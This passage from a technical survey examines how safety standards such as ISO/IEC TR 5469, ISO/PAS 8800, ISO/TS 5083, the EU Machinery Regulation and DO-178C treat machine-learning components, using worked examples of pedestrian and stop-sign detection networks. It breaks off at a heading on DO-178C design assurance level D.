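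A frozen model is still exposed to changes around it. TR 5469 gives the example of a model that determines how close an operator may safely stand to a machine. If somebody increases the machine's speed, the same measured distance may no longer be safe, even though neither the sensor nor the model has changed. The committee's answer is for the developer to define in advance which events will lead to retraining and what the team must then verify again.

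In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) objects that TR 5469 does not fit adaptive control, one of the earliest safety-critical uses of neural networks. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter whose network adjusted the controls in flight, so that the pilot could still steer normally if the aircraft lost some control surfaces. Ladkin criticises a description of AI in which a model stores knowledge and a conventional algorithm queries it. In an adaptive controller, the network helps decide the commands, and a wrong command can cause harm.

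The published edition instead describes a model and its parameters, which weakens this part of the criticism. Ladkin's conclusion still holds because a flight controller that learns during flight is at level A1, where the table does not provide for online learning.

### From properties to acceptance criteria

The committee describes a "three-stage realization principle" for technology that existing standards do not fully cover. The stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and human experts, and processing inputs to produce outputs. For a neural network, the second stage includes training and the third is inference. The stages are a way of looking at the system and do not replace the safety lifecycle.

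At each stage, the developer works through four steps:

1. Choose the properties the system needs, such as robustness to small changes in an image.
2. Break each property down into topics.
3. Find methods that address each topic.
4. Set criteria for accepting the results, with numerical limits where possible.

The developer must then argue that the criteria together meet a general principle of acceptable risk. One is that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Another, which ISO also used in its 2019 text on SOTIF, is comparison with existing systems.

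Annex B illustrates the property of "specifiability" with a car's camera network, where the question is how to specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image. One topic in the example is the labelling policy, under which two people independently mark the lane boundaries in every image, pixel by pixel, and a third checks a random 10%. A team with 100,000 images would need 210,000 annotations. The measure of success is the distribution of labelling quality, but the annex sets no threshold for it.

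The other topic is the content of the data set, which the annex illustrates with images of different road types in different weather, all taken in daytime. A team that copied this specification for the braking network would have no images of wheelchair users at dusk.

The main text of TR 5469 partly guards against such gaps by linking the data to the hazard analysis. The team checks that every safety-relevant scenario it has identified has matching data, and that the test data covers the reasonable variations of each scenario. It also checks that each variation has enough diverse data, and that the results stay stable when the input changes in ways a person would consider unimportant.

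Covering every variation quickly becomes impractical. Suppose a team describes each scene by five attributes, such as type of pedestrian, light, weather, road and distance, with four possible values for each. There are then 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Annex C suggests borrowing pair-wise coverage from software testing, in which every pair of values must occur together at least once. Here there are 160 pairs:

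10 pairs of attributes × 4 × 4 values = 160

Each scene contains ten pairs of values, so 16 well-chosen kinds of scene are enough to cover every pair. One of them will include a wheelchair user at dusk, but possibly only in dry weather and at close range. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 64 kinds of scene. The annex leaves the choice to the developer, who should consider how severe the risk is. Neither option ensures that wheelchair users are covered if nobody listed them as a type of pedestrian.

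### Protection around the model

The methods for Class II also include changes to the architecture. Egawa and Mariani describe three patterns. In the first, a conventional backup function takes over when a monitor detects unsafe conditions. The backup may perform less well than the network, and may do nothing if that is safe. In the second, a supervisor works like the safety envelope around an end-to-end driving network. In the third, used when neither of the others is available, developers can run several networks and compare or combine their outputs.

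Using several networks helps only if they do not all make the same mistake. Egawa and Mariani suggest using different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and hardware. Two networks trained on the same pictures could both miss the wheelchair user, even if their internal structures were very different.

A human supervisor is another option, though TR 5469 warns that people can add new risks. In its example, an automated car drives slowly because of black ice. The driver doesn't notice the ice, doesn't understand why the car is going so slowly, and takes over.

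### One network in several classes

A trained model depends on a processor, machine code, mathematical libraries, compilers and the framework in which developers define the network. The committee allows each of these elements to have its own class. For example, the C++ libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic can be Class I, because engineers can review them as software under Part 3 of IEC 61508, while the deep learning model that uses them is more likely to be Class II or III.

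Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the techniques in Part 3 of IEC 61508 row by row. Officially it covers only Class I elements, but many entries also discuss the model.

| Technique in IEC 61508-3 | Reading in Annex A |
|---|---|
| Error-detecting codes | Applicable as before |
| Limits on module size and complexity | Applicable to the libraries; for a model, count nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code |
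| Stateless or limited-state design | "Not appropriate" |

Error-detecting codes can be applied to machine learning as easily as under ISO 26262. The size limit has to be redefined, since a short program can run an enormous network. A limit on the number of nodes serves the original purpose only partly, because the number of nodes is a poor indicator of whether a person can understand the model.

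The entry on stateless design, a technique that limits how far a program's output depends on what happened earlier, is harder to understand. A frozen detector that examines each image separately appears to meet this aim quite well because it keeps no memory of the previous image, while a network that tracks people from image to image does not. The annex rejects the technique for both without giving a reason.

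The entry on tracing safety requirements to software uses an example close to the braking network, the problem of defining every case of a pedestrian, "e.g. a person on a wheelchair". It then cites IEC 61496, a standard for protective equipment on machines, which expresses person detection as a requirement that a certain number of pixels or measurements return a value within a tolerance. Such a requirement works with any technology, including AI. It suits a robot that must stop for anything in its path better than it suits a car that has to distinguish a person from a drink can.

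Stateless design is the only technique the annex rejects outright, but Salay and colleagues found about 40% of the unit-level techniques in ISO 26262 inapplicable. The standards differ, but much of the gap arises because Salay and colleagues asked whether a technique works on the trained component, while the annex often counts a technique as applicable because it works on the libraries. For some of these techniques, such as coding standards, the annex adds that applying them to the model is "very difficult". Certified tools are also a mixed case. Developers usually train models with off-the-shelf frameworks such as TensorFlow, while TensorRT, which converts a finished model into a form that runs in the product, has a certificate according to the annex.

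The annex contains no interpretation of "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", the row that started the argument. It states that the entry is under review for future editions of IEC 61508-3.

### Classifying a detector, a labelling tool and a comfort function

The braking network closely resembles the automotive example in Annex B. The network is at usage level A1 because it is part of a safety-related system that can brake without human approval. The annex puts such a network in Class II, on the grounds that methods exist to achieve the properties it needs.

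Suppose the developers also use a second network to label the training images. It never runs in the car, so it is at level B, and specifically B1 because the detector they build with it makes automated decisions. The labelling network is probably Class II as well, provided that people check enough of its labels. A tool used only in development still needs additional requirements because its errors can pass into the detector, for example if it labels a wheelchair user as a shopping trolley and nobody notices.

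A network that learns the driver's preferred cabin temperature can be at level D. The developer must separate it from the braking function, for example with a hypervisor, a program that isolates software running on the same processor. The network's class then makes no difference, and it may continue to learn on the road. The safety work is to show that the comfort network cannot overwrite the detector's memory or take its processing time.

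Not every comfort function qualifies. A network that adjusts the distance to the car ahead to suit the driver's taste is outside the emergency braking function, but it affects how often the car needs emergency braking. Suppose that happens once in 10,000 hours, and the braking function fails once in 1,000 emergencies:

10⁻⁴ emergencies per hour × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ failures to brake per hour

If the network learns to follow more closely and doubles the number of emergencies, the result doubles too, even though the braking function is as reliable as before. That puts the network at level C, where it is not allowed to learn on the road.

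### Does a class describe the technology?

A network's class depends on which methods are available, so it can change while the network stays the same. The committee wrote this into the definition of Class III, which refers to what was known "at the time of publication". If researchers found an adequate way to verify a kind of network in Class III, it would move to Class II. If its behaviour became completely explainable, it could in theory move to Class I.

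A component's class depends on both the technology and its application. The technology matters because simple, readable models are the ones that existing methods can handle. The application matters because developers choose the necessary properties case by case, so the same network might be Class II in a warehouse with constant lighting and Class III in city traffic. A class therefore describes a technology in a particular use at a particular time.

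Using a standard that changes over time is defensible, because a fixed list of approved network types would soon have been out of date. German law on product safety and liability already uses such standards. Becker and colleagues list the "state of the art" and the more demanding "state of science and technology". The drawback is that a statement such as "this detector is Class II" means little without the date of the classification and the detector's intended use.

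The boundary between Class II and Class III is a more serious weakness, because it depends on whether the available methods are good enough, and the developer is the first to judge that. Annex B puts the car's camera network in Class II because methods exist for all the properties the network needs, but it gives details for only one, specifiability. Robustness is another of those properties, and according to Annex C, ensuring it "is currently a difficult problem". An assessor could reasonably accept that methods exist and still doubt that they reduce the risk enough. The committee that wrote ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles decided not to use the classes explicitly.

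Ladkin proposes describing the model itself by whether its answers are accurate and whether it can produce a chain of reasoning that justifies them. For example, a network that looks for anomalies in medical scans may be accurate even though nobody has precisely defined an anomaly. Accuracy and the ability to justify answers are closer to being properties of the technology, and an assessor can ask for evidence of each. But they don't tell the developer which standard to apply, which is the purpose of the classes.

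### From report to specification

ISO and the IEC are turning TR 5469 into a technical specification, TS 22440, in three parts. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. The standards catalogue Genorma lists 6 May 2024 as the registration date of Part 1. According to DIN, developers are to use Part 1 together with the applicable functional safety standards, so it will not replace IEC 61508.

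The AI committee wrote TR 5469 in liaison with the functional safety experts, but according to BSI, a joint working group of the AI and functional safety committees is writing TS 22440. A shared text should make it easier to bring the requirements into IEC 61508 later. Serbia's standards institute lists Part 3 of TS 22440 as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

The IEC is revising IEC 61508 at the same time. IEC (2025) is a draft of the new Part 4, which contains the definitions. The software consultancy Gofore (2025) reports that a companion document, TR 61508-3-3, now gives recommendations for object-oriented languages such as C++. According to Annex A of TR 5469, some of the 2010 coding rules do not suit modern object-oriented software, so the new recommendations help with the Class I layers of a network, but they do not address the weights.

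CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, has also drafted an amendment on AI and machine learning to the European standard for railway software. It sent the draft, *Railway Applications* (2026), out for comment in April 2026 and plans to publish the amendment in April 2027.

### Self-evolving safety components under EU law

For machines sold in the European Union, the classification also affects who must check the product. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for a new Machinery Regulation would have required a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, to test every AI component with a safety function. Becker and colleagues explain that manufacturers could no longer have checked these components themselves, because the Commission thought there was too little experience with them.

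Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which the EU adopted in 2023, is narrower. It singles out safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines that have such systems built in. The manufacturer must involve a notified body even if it has followed every relevant European standard. The manufacturer can submit a specimen for examination and then control production against it, have its whole quality system approved, or have each machine verified. For a machine with a built-in system, this mandatory assessment covers only that system. The adopted text set 20 January 2027 as the general date of application.

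The regulation also requires the manufacturer to set limits for the safety functions in the risk assessment. The machine must not change its own settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers frozen models. It could cover only systems that keep learning in use, or also models whose behaviour developed through training before sale. The narrower reading is closer to the term's ordinary meaning, but the broader one fits the Commission's original concern, since a frozen network can be just as hard to understand.

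The question arises for only one of the two examples in Annex B of TR 5469, a driverless warehouse truck that uses a frozen neural network to judge distances and decide when to stop. The other example, the pedestrian detector in a car, comes under separate legislation for road vehicles. On the narrow reading, the truck's manufacturer might not need a notified body for the network. A truck that continued to learn would certainly need one, but its safety function would be at level A1, where TR 5469 allows only offline learning. The notified body would therefore have no requirements in TR 5469 to check the truck against.

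## ISO/PAS 8800: an AI element under two existing standards

TR 5469 explains how to approach AI in a safety function but sets no requirements that an assessor could check. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, sets such requirements for road vehicles. It divides the errors of a trained model between two standards that carmakers already use, ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies, and adds more detailed rules on data, training and evidence. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore combines all three ways of classifying a model. It still treats the code that runs the network as software, but it gives the model its own rules and derives the model's required performance from the vehicle.

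### A new working group

The original project proposal, BSI's *Road Vehicles -- Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, identifies gaps in ISO 26262 on how to implement AI components safely and on supporting processes such as qualifying tools. It also proposes harmonising the guidance on machine learning, which was spread over annexes to ISO 21448 and an earlier report on automated driving.

ISO gave the work on ISO/PAS 8800 to a new working group, WG 14, "Safety and Artificial Intelligence", in the subcommittee responsible for ISO 26262. UL reports that experts from industry and universities in 17 countries took part. Simon Burton, first author of the study on Porsche's tyre-noise classifier, led the group. According to *Portrait of Simon Burton* (2023), published by Fraunhofer IKS, the German research institute where he then worked, he had spent 20 years in the car industry and wanted to bring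 machine learning and safety engineering closer together. The need for people from both fields may be why ISO didn't leave the work to the functional safety group alone.

*Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) explains that the group chose a publicly available specification because ISO can produce one faster than a full standard, which is an advantage when the technology changes quickly. In March 2023 Simkin expected publication within a year, but the document didn't appear until December 2024.

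The introduction to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that AI has too many applications, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements on processes or products. The document therefore concentrates on principles that help a team build a safety argument for its own project. Most of its requirements concern what the team must define, analyse and justify, and the team has to work out the numbers itself.

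### Malfunctions and insufficiencies

Developers tailor or extend ISO 26262 to address malfunctions, and extend the concepts of ISO 21448 to address insufficiencies. The August 2024 draft listed the relevant parts of ISO 26262 as Part 4 (system development), Part 6 (software) and Part 8 (supporting processes), but the published text refers to the whole series.

A team that applies ISO/PAS 8800 must still fulfil ISO 26262 to argue that random hardware faults and "classic systematic faults" cause no unreasonable risk. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for BSI, restates this requirement. The word "classic" distinguishes a programmer's mistake from a flaw that a model acquires in training.

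Hazard analysis stays at the vehicle level, and the engineers responsible for the whole car give the AI team a safety requirement to meet. This is sensible because an error by the same network could be harmless in a parking display and deadly in a braking function.

ISO/PAS 8800 also covers functions that ISO 21448 does not. ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on the car's awareness of its surroundings. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise performance, which only ISO/PAS 8800 covers. Such a unit can still have an insufficiency. For example, if its training data came only from lowland roads, it might choose poor settings at high altitude even though every part worked correctly.

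Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, examined a similar case, a model that estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. They found ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 sufficient because the system has no cameras or radar. An error can still be serious. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the cabin.

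### Why the technology classes are missing

The proposers of ISO/PAS 8800 had intended to build on TR 5469, and ISO adapted the report's general framework on safety properties, testing, development tools and redundant architectures. But the specification does not explicitly use the report's technology classes or usage levels. ISO explains that developers can tell whether the guidance applies by checking whether a safety requirement has been allocated to the AI. The usage levels can still help them find those requirements.

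ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI that performs a function or acts as a safety mechanism, which ISO notes corresponds to usage levels A1, A2 and C. A cabin-temperature network at level D is therefore outside its scope. It also gives no specific guidance on AI tools, such as a network that labels training images, although one clause covers confidence in the tools used to develop a model.

ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient for some AI and says this case corresponds to Class I. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *AI regulation and AI standardization*, ISO/PAS 8800 covers neural networks as well as AI methods that are easier to understand and often more suitable for safety functions.

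Because ISO/PAS 8800 has no classes, a team must justify with evidence that its chosen technology can meet the safety requirements, rather than declare its network Class II. The drawback is that ISO/PAS 8800 has no equivalent to TR 5469's category for technology that no known method can make safe enough. A team may discover that its technology belongs in that category only when it fails to complete its justification.

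### What belongs to the model

The specification divides AI technology into layers. An AI system provides a function and contains one or more AI components. A component can be an AI model, such as a trained network with its weights, or a step that prepares the model's input or processes its output. Skoglund and colleagues explain that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and its models, while ISO 26262 still covers the rest of the vehicle function and all components that are not models, even those inside an AI system.

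In the braking function, ordinary code resizes the camera image, the network finds people in it, and more code discards impossible detections. ISO 26262 covers the first and last steps, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network. Whether weights are code or calibration data therefore matters somewhat less, because the model they belong to has its own rules.

Skoglund and colleagues used the same division to assign the work on the battery estimator. A simple non-AI monitor checks voltage and temperature, and blocks any model output that could lead to overheating. Like the safety envelope around an end-to-end network, the monitor can take on the strict safety requirements, but only if it can intervene however the model fails.

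The team took the usual measures against sensor failures from ISO 26262 and assigned each to the monitor or the model. Three concerns remained with the model:

- noticing during operation that its output has frozen or is oscillating
- detecting constant offsets by comparing its output with known test patterns
- responding correctly when a sensor reading is out of range

The researchers then disturbed the sensor inputs to see how the model failed. They also wanted monitoring in service to check that the training data was still valid, because batteries behave differently as they age.

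### From root cause to collision

ISO 21448 traces harm back to an insufficiency and the condition that triggers it. ISO/PAS 8800 goes further back, to classes of root cause. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) had already described a similar chain, in which causes such as incomplete knowledge of the environment, or a change in conditions since training, leave a model with insufficiencies. Certain inputs expose these insufficiencies, and the model gives a wrong output. A later processing step may still catch the error before it affects the vehicle.

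Suppose the instructions for labelling staff do not mention wheelchairs, and several people label wheelchair users as shopping trolleys. This omission is the root cause. The network trained on these labels recognises wheelchair users poorly, which is the insufficiency, and a wheelchair user crossing at dusk triggers a wrong output. The car still brakes if the radar detects the person, but otherwise the error becomes hazardous behaviour.

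Engineers can work along the chain in both directions. Before testing, they can treat each possible insufficiency as a failure mode, ask what might cause it, and evaluate how well the measures in their design suppress those causes. Skoglund and colleagues explain that after a failed test, engineers estimate the risk and look for the cause in the safety requirements, the data or the design of the model. They then change whatever caused the error, which may be the development process.

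This makes the dispute over whether a wrong label is a fault or an insufficiency less important, because the label is part of the chain and somebody has to analyse it either way. It is still hard to prove that a wrong label caused a particular miss, because correcting the labels and retraining also changes the rest of the network.

### From a limit per 1,000 miles to a limit per frame

The AI team refines the safety requirements it receives until it can test a model against them. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists other inputs to this step, including the definition of the input space, the desired safety properties, the safety analyses and any insufficiencies that appear in operation. Each refined requirement must trace back to an allocated requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of insufficiency.

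Hawkins illustrates the refinement with a network that detects stop signs. The vehicle analysis sets how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing that number by how many signs the car passes in that distance gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. For example, if the car passed 200 signs and could miss one, the acceptable probability would be 0.5%.

The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the system architect next uses the car's speed and braking distance to work out how many of those frames need a detection. In Hawkins's example, the network must detect and correctly locate a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Other requirements limit false detections and allow a position error of at most 1.2 metres.

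Measuring frames instead of signs can hide a serious weakness. If all signs appear in equally many frames, a network that misses a scattered 5% of each sign's frames scores 95%, and so does one that detects 19 of every 20 signs in every frame but never detects the twentieth. The first network's misses would hardly matter, but the second network misses 10 of the 200 signs, ten times the limit. A frame requirement therefore needs a second test that counts whole signs, or whole people for a pedestrian detector.

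Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well it places them. It measures position by the overlap between the predicted and true boxes in the image, whereas the safety requirement is in metres on the road. Hawkins therefore requires a justification that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements. This is probably the weakest step in the example, because accurate placement can offset missed signs in the combined score but doesn't make up for them on the road.

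If the network cannot meet a requirement, or meets it only for some inputs, the AI team must report this to the engineers responsible for the whole system, who can add another sensor or restrict the operating conditions. In Hawkins's tests, the chosen model kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. The vehicle engineers might therefore let the car operate only up to a certain level of fog. Hawkins also wants evidence that the model sees signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. The haze result supports that claim only if someone has measured how well people do with comparable images.

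### A lifecycle for the data

ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset almost like a component. The team writes requirements for it, designs it, builds it, checks it against the requirements, validates it for its purpose and maintains it. A safety analysis identifies insufficiencies in the data that could make the model violate a safety requirement, and the data requirements must include countermeasures. An assessor must be able to trace each data requirement to a safety requirement for the AI. This addresses the tracing problem that missing training images cause under ISO 26262.

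In the stop-sign example, the data requirements cover relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, much as in AMLAS, the York method. The data came from German roads, while the car was to drive in Britain. The team removed images of signs that British roads do not have, but removing images does not add the British signs that German roads lack. Some wildlife warning signs were rare, so the team merged them into one class. That may be harmless for deer and cattle, but if the team building the braking network merged wheelchair users into a general pedestrian class for the same reason, the balanced class totals would hide the shortage of images of wheelchair users.

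Completeness proved harder. Hawkins lists six features that vary, such as rain, glare and damage to the sign, and requires samples for every viable combination. Three features have four settings each and three have three:

4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations

The dataset has only about 52,000 images, but its 43 classes of sign give 74,304 combinations of sign and conditions. Some combinations are impossible, and one image can contain several signs, but real photographs could hardly have covered the rest. The example adds fog with simple mathematical models, and rain and glare with generative AI. People then inspect a random sample of the synthetic images. This can reveal obvious mistakes but may miss subtle differences from real rain that affect a network.

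The verification data is separate, as in AMLAS, and people outside the development team create it. In Hawkins, this set also need not be balanced, unlike the training data, and it contains extra examples of extreme and difficult conditions, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

Teams that use public data can compare it with ISO's criteria before they spend money on training. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reviews driving datasets and related studies by data type, the conditions they cover and the ISO/PAS 8800 safety properties they address. Such a comparison can expose a gap in the data, but the team must still check the labels.

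### Annexes C and F: the unit in a neural network

Annex C contains ISO's own analysis of the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, which covers Parts 4 and 6 in the draft. Salay and Czarnecki's earlier analysis covered only Part 6, and in that part's clause on architecture it examined only methods for fault tolerance. By including Part 4, ISO extended the analysis to the design of the system around the model.

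The annex is informative, so a company still has to justify its own departures from Part 6. But the company can now cite an ISO text in doing so, which partly answers Spanfelner and colleagues' warning against individual solutions.

Annex F covers how to identify software units in systems based on neural networks. A unit is the smallest piece of software that Part 6 requires developers to specify and test separately, so its size affects what the tests can show. If each layer is a unit, engineers can specify its arithmetic exactly and test it completely, but those tests don't show whether the network detects pedestrians. Engineers can test pedestrian detection by treating the whole network as one unit, but that unit is very large and has no complete specification.

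*Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) uses the larger unit for a lane-detection network. It treats the frozen network, including its weights, as the result of both unit design and the next step, unit implementation. Nobody may change the network during unit testing. In ordinary software, engineers can compare the code with the design that preceded it. Training produces the design and the implementation together, so engineers can't make that comparison and the safety argument has to rely more on tests.

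A practical solution is to test the functions that carry out the arithmetic as ordinary units and the trained network as a larger unit with statistical requirements. The team must not use evidence about one in place of evidence about the other.

### An argument that continues after release

The evidence from all these steps goes into an assurance argument, ISO's term for a safety case. UL 4600 requires one for the whole vehicle. Under ISO/PAS 8800 the argument covers the AI system, and the engineers responsible for the vehicle can include it in theirs. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that ISO presents the argument as work that continues throughout the system's life, so a team should not wait until the end of the project to write it.

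ISO includes an example structure for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled data. The draft also shows how to add separate arguments for trusting an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. For the braking network, a claim might rest on the assumption that the test images represent real traffic. A separate argument would include who compared the images with real traffic and what they found.

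The safety argument uses both quantitative targets and qualitative reasoning, so the team also has to explain why a miss rate measured on test data should hold on the road.

After release, the developer collects field data, evaluates new risks and periodically reassesses the argument. A developer that retrains the model must plan how to validate, approve and deploy it again. The clause on operation also covers technical measures in the car and guidance to prevent misuse.

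*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes one such measure, a monitor that compares a model's behaviour with formal rules while the car is running. The monitor can trigger a safe state, and it records violations that engineers can use to improve the model or the rules. The paper presents it both as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262 and as support for the operational clauses of ISO/PAS 8800, and calls this a clear path to certification. That seems optimistic for perception, because a monitor that enforces a rule such as "a pedestrian does not vanish between two frames" still cannot detect a person whom no sensor has detected.

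### ISO/TS 5083 and automated driving

ISO/PAS 8800 is not limited to any one vehicle function, and ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from April 2025, applies it to automated driving. The specification, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO, 2025), covers design, testing and activities after release for Level 3 and Level 4. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions but can ask a person to take over. At Level 4, it does not need a person to take over within its operational design domain.

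Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems. ISO developed the two documents in parallel and harmonised ideas from a draft of the annex in ISO/PAS 8800. The main text covers the level above the model, where engineers set safety objectives for the driving system and can derive requirements for a model. ISO registered a revision of the specification on 1 December 2025, according to its project entry.

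ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to convert the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that those two standards do not provide this conversion for Level 3 systems. If so, an AI team could meet its target error rates without anyone knowing whether they keep the vehicle's risk acceptable.

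The criticism is sound, and it also applies to the stop-sign example, which takes a permissible number of misses as given. But it concerns the relationship between the vehicle and its parts more than machine learning. The framework distinguishes trained from conventional components only where necessary, because its statistical methods work largely the same way for both. One exception is overfitting, in which a model performs well on its training data but poorly on new data.

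### Early use and criticism

Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld analysed twelve interviews with practitioners and researchers, and their small study suggests that companies had done little to adopt ISO/PAS 8800 formally by mid-2026. Some individuals knew the specification, but their organisations largely lacked a formal framework for conforming to it. Problems arose throughout development. Carmakers increasingly release software in small, frequent steps, but many check compliance only afterwards. Finding a problem late is especially expensive with a trained model, because the team may have to collect new data, retrain the model and verify it again.

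The two researchers recommend checking conformance during development and mapped selected clauses to development phases. They evaluated their proposals through six interviews, so there is little evidence so far that the method reduces the work in practice. In Fraunhofer IKS's *Interview with Moritz Schneider*, Schneider calls wider adoption and further development of ISO/PAS 8800 the next major step towards safe autonomous vehicles.

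*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) considers large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, as part of a vehicle's control system. It finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for such models. A model may respond too slowly and delay steering, or it may have poor value alignment, meaning that its behaviour does not match what people intend. ISO gives value alignment only a few short sections.

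Part of the difficulty is that an outside company usually trains a language model before the carmaker receives it, so the carmaker may not know what the training data contained. The carmaker can add checks around the model but may be unable to produce the dataset evidence that ISO requires. The specification does not exclude language models, but ISO states that the document concentrates on established, well-understood classes of machine learning.

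### From one specification to a series

On 10 February 2026, ISO registered proposals to split the specification into Part 1, on definitions and concepts, and Part 2, on general requirements. ISO's *New work items* (2026) lists both as publicly available specifications. The committee changed this plan in March. On 3 March, it entered a preliminary project for a full International Standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), and on 16 March it abandoned the other version of Part 2, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026).

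Both parts became registered projects for full standards on 7 October. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) is to contain the AI safety lifecycle and requirements that do not depend on a particular technology or application. Later parts can add detail for methods such as machine learning.

The scope has also been simplified from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" in the 2024 document to just "AI errors". This could mean a more unified treatment, but a scope statement is too short to show whether the division between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 will change.

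WG 14 is also working on examples. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) records that work on a technical report about them began on 2 June. The 2024 specification remains the one to use until the new standards appear.

### The work products for the pedestrian detector

The team developing the braking network would need the following work products, which Hawkins lists for the phases in his example. The right-hand column applies them to the case of the wheelchair user at dusk.

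| Work product | Content for the braking network |
|---|---|
| Input space definition | Roads, light, weather and types of pedestrian, plus the camera's resolution and image format |
| AI safety requirements | Maximum miss rates, including a separate one for wheelchair users in poor light |
| Known insufficiencies | Conditions in which the network misses too many people, reported to the vehicle engineers |
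| Architecture and development process | The choice of network and the measures against its errors, with reasons |
| Implemented AI component | The trained network |
| Dataset lifecycle and requirements | How many wheelchair users and dusk scenes the data must contain, and how staff label them |
| Evidence from the dataset lifecycle and safety analyses | Label checks, counts for each group and a search for missing groups |
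| Verification report | Results on separate test data, with a pass or fail criterion for each test |
| Integrated AI system and validation report | The network running in the car, and evidence that the car meets the original safety requirement |

The assurance argument links these documents. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires work products for safety management, the safety analysis of the AI system, operation, and confidence in tools.

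ISO does not set a maximum miss rate for wheelchair users, so the team has to choose and justify one. Suppose it allows the network to miss at most 1 in 100 at dusk. By the zero-event formula, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent encounters without a miss. A test car that meets a wheelchair user at dusk about once in 2,000 hours, as in the earlier calculation, would need 600,000 hours of ordinary driving. The dataset requirements would therefore have to call for seeking out or staging such scenes. They would also have to specify different people, wheelchairs, clothing and streets, because 300 images of one volunteer on one evening are closer to one independent encounter than to 300.

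## DO-178C: neural networks as ordinary airborne software

Aviation had no counterpart to ISO/PAS 8800 when engineers first proposed neural networks for aircraft. Three researchers in Germany and the United States therefore examined how far developers could rely on DO-178C, the existing standard for airborne software. They concluded that a network could meet the standard if its failure would have only minor consequences. By then, a joint industry committee had found the existing standards inadequate for machine learning.

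### The chain from requirement to code

DO-178C is the primary document that authorities in the United States, Europe and Canada use to approve software in commercial aircraft, according to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023). It consists mostly of objectives, which are results the developer must demonstrate, such as accurate and consistent requirements. The developer chooses the activities to achieve them, whereas Part 6 of ISO 26262 also rates particular techniques.

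High-level requirements describe what the software must do, and low-level requirements describe its design in enough detail for a programmer to write source code from them. A compiler then turns the source code into the executable program. At each step the developer records links so an assessor can trace requirements to code and tests, and code back to requirements.

Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure two kinds of coverage. Requirements coverage shows whether every requirement has a test. Structural coverage shows whether those tests ran every part of the code. If no test reached a part of the code, that part may do something nobody asked for, or a requirement or test may be missing.

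The development assurance level (DAL) determines how much of this the developer must show. Only 13 of the 50 objectives for development and verification apply at DAL D, where the developer mainly writes high-level requirements, checks them and tests the program against them. At DAL C, the developer must also account for the low-level requirements and the source code, and show that the tests ran every statement. DAL B adds coverage of every decision in the code, and DAL A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which ISO 26262 highly recommends at ASIL D. At DAL A and B, someone other than the developer must verify many of the results.

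### The link that a trained network breaks

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) examines how these objectives apply to a network that stops learning before it enters service. The program that runs the network poses little difficulty because it multiplies and adds, and a programmer can trace the multiplication routine to a low-level requirement for matrix arithmetic.

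A neural network breaks the link between the high-level requirements and the design. If a high-level requirement is to detect every red airport sign, nobody can say which weights implement it. The developer then cannot trace the design to the requirement, check the design by reading it, or show that the tests cover everything the weights do.

Structural coverage is as uninformative for a neural network under DO-178C as it is under ISO 26262. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single random input exercised 100% of a network's code.

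| What the developer must show | DAL D | DAL C | Possible for a trained network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements are accurate and consistent | Yes | Yes | Yes, by review |
| The program meets its high-level requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes, by testing |
| Low-level requirements trace to high-level ones | No | Yes | No |
| Tests cover the low-level requirements | No | Yes | No |
| Tests run every statement | No | Yes | Yes, but with little meaning |

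### How a network can pass at DAL D

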